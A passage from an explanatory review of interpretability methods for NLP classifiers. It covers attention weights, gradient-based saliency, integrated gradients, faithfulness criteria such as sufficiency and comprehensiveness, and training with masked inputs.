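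They tested the method on five datasets with five encoders and two forms of attention. They deleted words from the text itself and recorded how often deleting the top-ranked word flipped the decision, and what share of the words they had to delete before it flipped. One ranking used the attention weights, and another multiplied each weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, as Serrano and Smith had done. Each cell of the table gives the result for ordinary attention, then for the simplest version of the new method.

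| Encoder | Share deleted before a flip, ranked by attention | Share deleted, ranked by attention × gradient | Flips from the top word, ranked by attention | Flips from the top word, ranked by attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 56% → 48% | 44% → 20% | 6.2% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 12.8% |
| BiGRU (also recurrent) | 57% → 45% | 43% → 16% | 6.2% → 5.7% | 8.3% → 14.2% |
| Convolutional | 45% → 47% | 27% → 16% | 9.3% → 6.2% | 13.9% → 14.7% |
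| Word by word | 41% → 43% | 17% → 15% | 8.0% → 6.0% | 13.7% → 14.6% |
| BERT | 59% → 46% | 52% → 29% | 4.8% → 6.2% | 5.7% → 8.0% |

With the gradient included, the recurrent encoders improved the most and nearly matched the word-by-word encoder. Accuracy barely changed. For the BiLSTM with additive attention, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on SST and fell from 0.89 to 0.87 on the anemia summaries.

With attention alone, the results were much weaker, and the top word flipped fewer decisions than before in every encoder except BERT. This is probably because the attention weight leaves out s_i, which the model now relies on. If the output layer is linear, the gradient of the class score with respect to α_i is s_i (w · h_i). Multiplying this by the weight gives α_i s_i (w · h_i), which is exactly what position i contributes to the class score. So the method improved explanations based on these contributions,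 but a heat map of the attention weights alone would often be a worse explanation than before.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared their best ranking with three methods that don't use attention. Their ranking needed fewer deletions to flip a model's decision in 40 of 50 combinations of dataset, encoder and attention type. But they applied the other three methods to models without the added scores, and a fair comparison would use the same model for every method. Those three methods usually needed fewer deletions on models with the added scores than on models without them, so part of the advantage must come from those models' decisions being easier to flip.

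### Saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova question why anyone should repair attention when the goal is to show a developer which input words led to a prediction. They see no argument for using attention for this purpose, because saliency methods are designed for it. Saliency methods take account of the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in it. Attention's practical advantages are also small, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

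The simplest of these methods is gradient times input, the formula that Ding and colleagues used for word alignment. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a change at a given input position. Multiplying it by the word's embedding estimates how much the actual word at that position contributed to the output.

This estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", each word is represented by a single number (1 if present, 0 if absent), and the score for the positive class is the sum of the two numbers, capped at 1. With both words present, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. A small change to either number leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and neither word gets any credit.

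Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b with no information, such as a vector of zeros for every word, and moving to the real input in m small steps. It averages the gradients along the way:

(1/m) Σ_k ∇f_i(b + (k/m)(x − b)) · (x_i − b_i)

Here x_i is the embedding of word i, and ∇f_i is the gradient of the output f with respect to it. In the example, both numbers rise together from 0 to 1. The score rises with them, reaches 1 when both are at 0.5, and then stays there. Each word's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. The two words therefore get equal credit, and their values add up to the score of 1. However, the result depends on the baseline, and the intermediate inputs along the path don't correspond to any real text.

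Bastings and Filippova decline to endorse a particular saliency method, but the choice can matter a great deal. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five methods on 500 texts from each of five datasets. The methods included integrated gradients and LIME, which masks random words many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The average Kendall's τ between methods was 0.43 for a BiLSTM. It was only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer, so two methods agreed on the order of about 55% of word pairs on average. On IMDB reviews, the correlation between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.65 for the BiLSTM but 0.11 for DistilBERT.

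In the transformer, the methods correlated with attention at about 0.17, slightly more than with one another. (The attention scores there came from a procedure that combines all the layers.)

Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of the methods, rather than concluding that the methods are bad. By that test, at most one method could be close to the ideal explanation of the transformer. But they argue that a ranking of words captures only a small part of what a model does, and that several different rankings might capture it equally well. That is reasonable, but a developer still has to act on one ranking, and a different method could give quite another. The advice to use saliency methods is most convincing for recurrent sentiment classifiers, where the methods largely agree, and less convincing for transformers and pairs of sentences.

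### Studying the attention layer itself

Bastings and Filippova accept that attention's role in a model is worth studying in its own right. If a speech recognizer skips part of a recording, its developer may want to know whether the attention jumped ahead. Saliency would show that the missing sounds had little effect on the transcript, but not whether the attention jumped past them or the encoder failed to represent them. The attention weights can show the jump directly.

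Sometimes an explanation needs both attention and gradients. In the speech recognizer that Schmitt and colleagues studied, the attention ran backwards and the gradients ran forwards. Neither alone would have established that the encoder had reversed the order of the information.

Attention may also suit users who don't need to know what the model did. Bastings and Filippova cite Strout and colleagues (2019), who found that attention trained under supervision helped people finish a task faster than random or ordinary attention did. The speedup doesn't show that the supervised attention was faithful to the model.

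### Enough words or necessary words

Choosing between explanations requires a measure of faithfulness, and two common ones come from DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Let s(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the text x, and let R be the words that an explanation selects. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good set of selected words, R, has low sufficiency, meaning that the words support the prediction nearly as well as the full text, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing them weakens the prediction. For a heat map, R is usually the k words with the highest values.

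In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", an explanation that selects only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency value of 0, because that word alone keeps the score at 1. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value here, because "wonderful" keeps the score at 1 when "superb" is removed.

The two measures can also rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct an input with four features, such as words, and a model that gives it a score of 20. Dividing the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities. The table compares two explanations that each select two features.

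| Selected features | Score with these alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

The first explanation is more faithful by sufficiency, and the second is more faithful by comprehensiveness. A third explanation does worse than both on each measure. It gives each feature a value equal to the drop in score when only that feature is removed (12, 3, 2 and 1), so it selects features 1 and 2. Yet it is perfect by another published criterion, infidelity, which in this example measures how well an explanation's values predict the effect of removing one feature at a time. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen with real models.

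Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single criterion of faithfulness is the right one. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must describe the model's behavior accurately, but the same explanation can be interpreted in different ways. Highlighting "superb" could mean that the word was enough for the prediction or that the prediction depended on it, and each claim needs a different test. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, what counts as a good response from the model, and how they combine the results. They think the choice of criterion should depend on what the explanation is for.

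Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One proposed method splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the late payment and the inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice would give an applicant whose credit use was misreported no reason to check it.

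The same reasoning applies to heat maps. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the word "she" should use comprehensiveness or a similar test of what happens without the word, while someone who wants a short excerpt that could stand in for a long document should use sufficiency. A heat map of attention weights doesn't indicate which way to read it. Developers may pick the criterion that makes their method look best, so Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choice and the reasons for it.

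### Testing with inputs the model knows

All these criteria compare the model's output on the real text with its output on an altered one, so Bastings and Filippova's concern about inputs unlike the training data applies to them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this concern with a formal condition they call validity, which allows a test to use only alterations the model has learned to handle in training. Replacing words with zeros or random words usually violates this condition.

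To address this, they trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to restore words hidden behind a special mask marker. The share of hidden words varies from none to all, so the model learns that the marker means nothing is known about a position. Replacing a word with the marker then gives a meaningful measure of its importance. Besides validity, they also require an explanation to correctly predict how much the output will change.

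The evidence comes from the developer, Guide Labs, and concerns a model with 8 billion parameters that is neither recurrent nor convolutional. But a BiLSTM can be trained with words hidden at random, and Tutek and Šnajder did this with 15% of the words. Such training should prepare a model for tests that remove a few words, but it prepares a model poorly for sufficiency tests, which remove four fifths of the text when an explanation selects one fifth. The equivalent for erasure at the attention layer would be to set random attention weights to zero during training.

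Training on inputs with gaps produces a different model, so it can't make tests of an existing model valid. It may also teach the model to rely on several words where one would be enough, so deleting any single word would have less effect. And it doesn't resolve the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Even if the four-feature model had been trained on every possible combination of missing features, the two measures would still give their best scores to different explanations.
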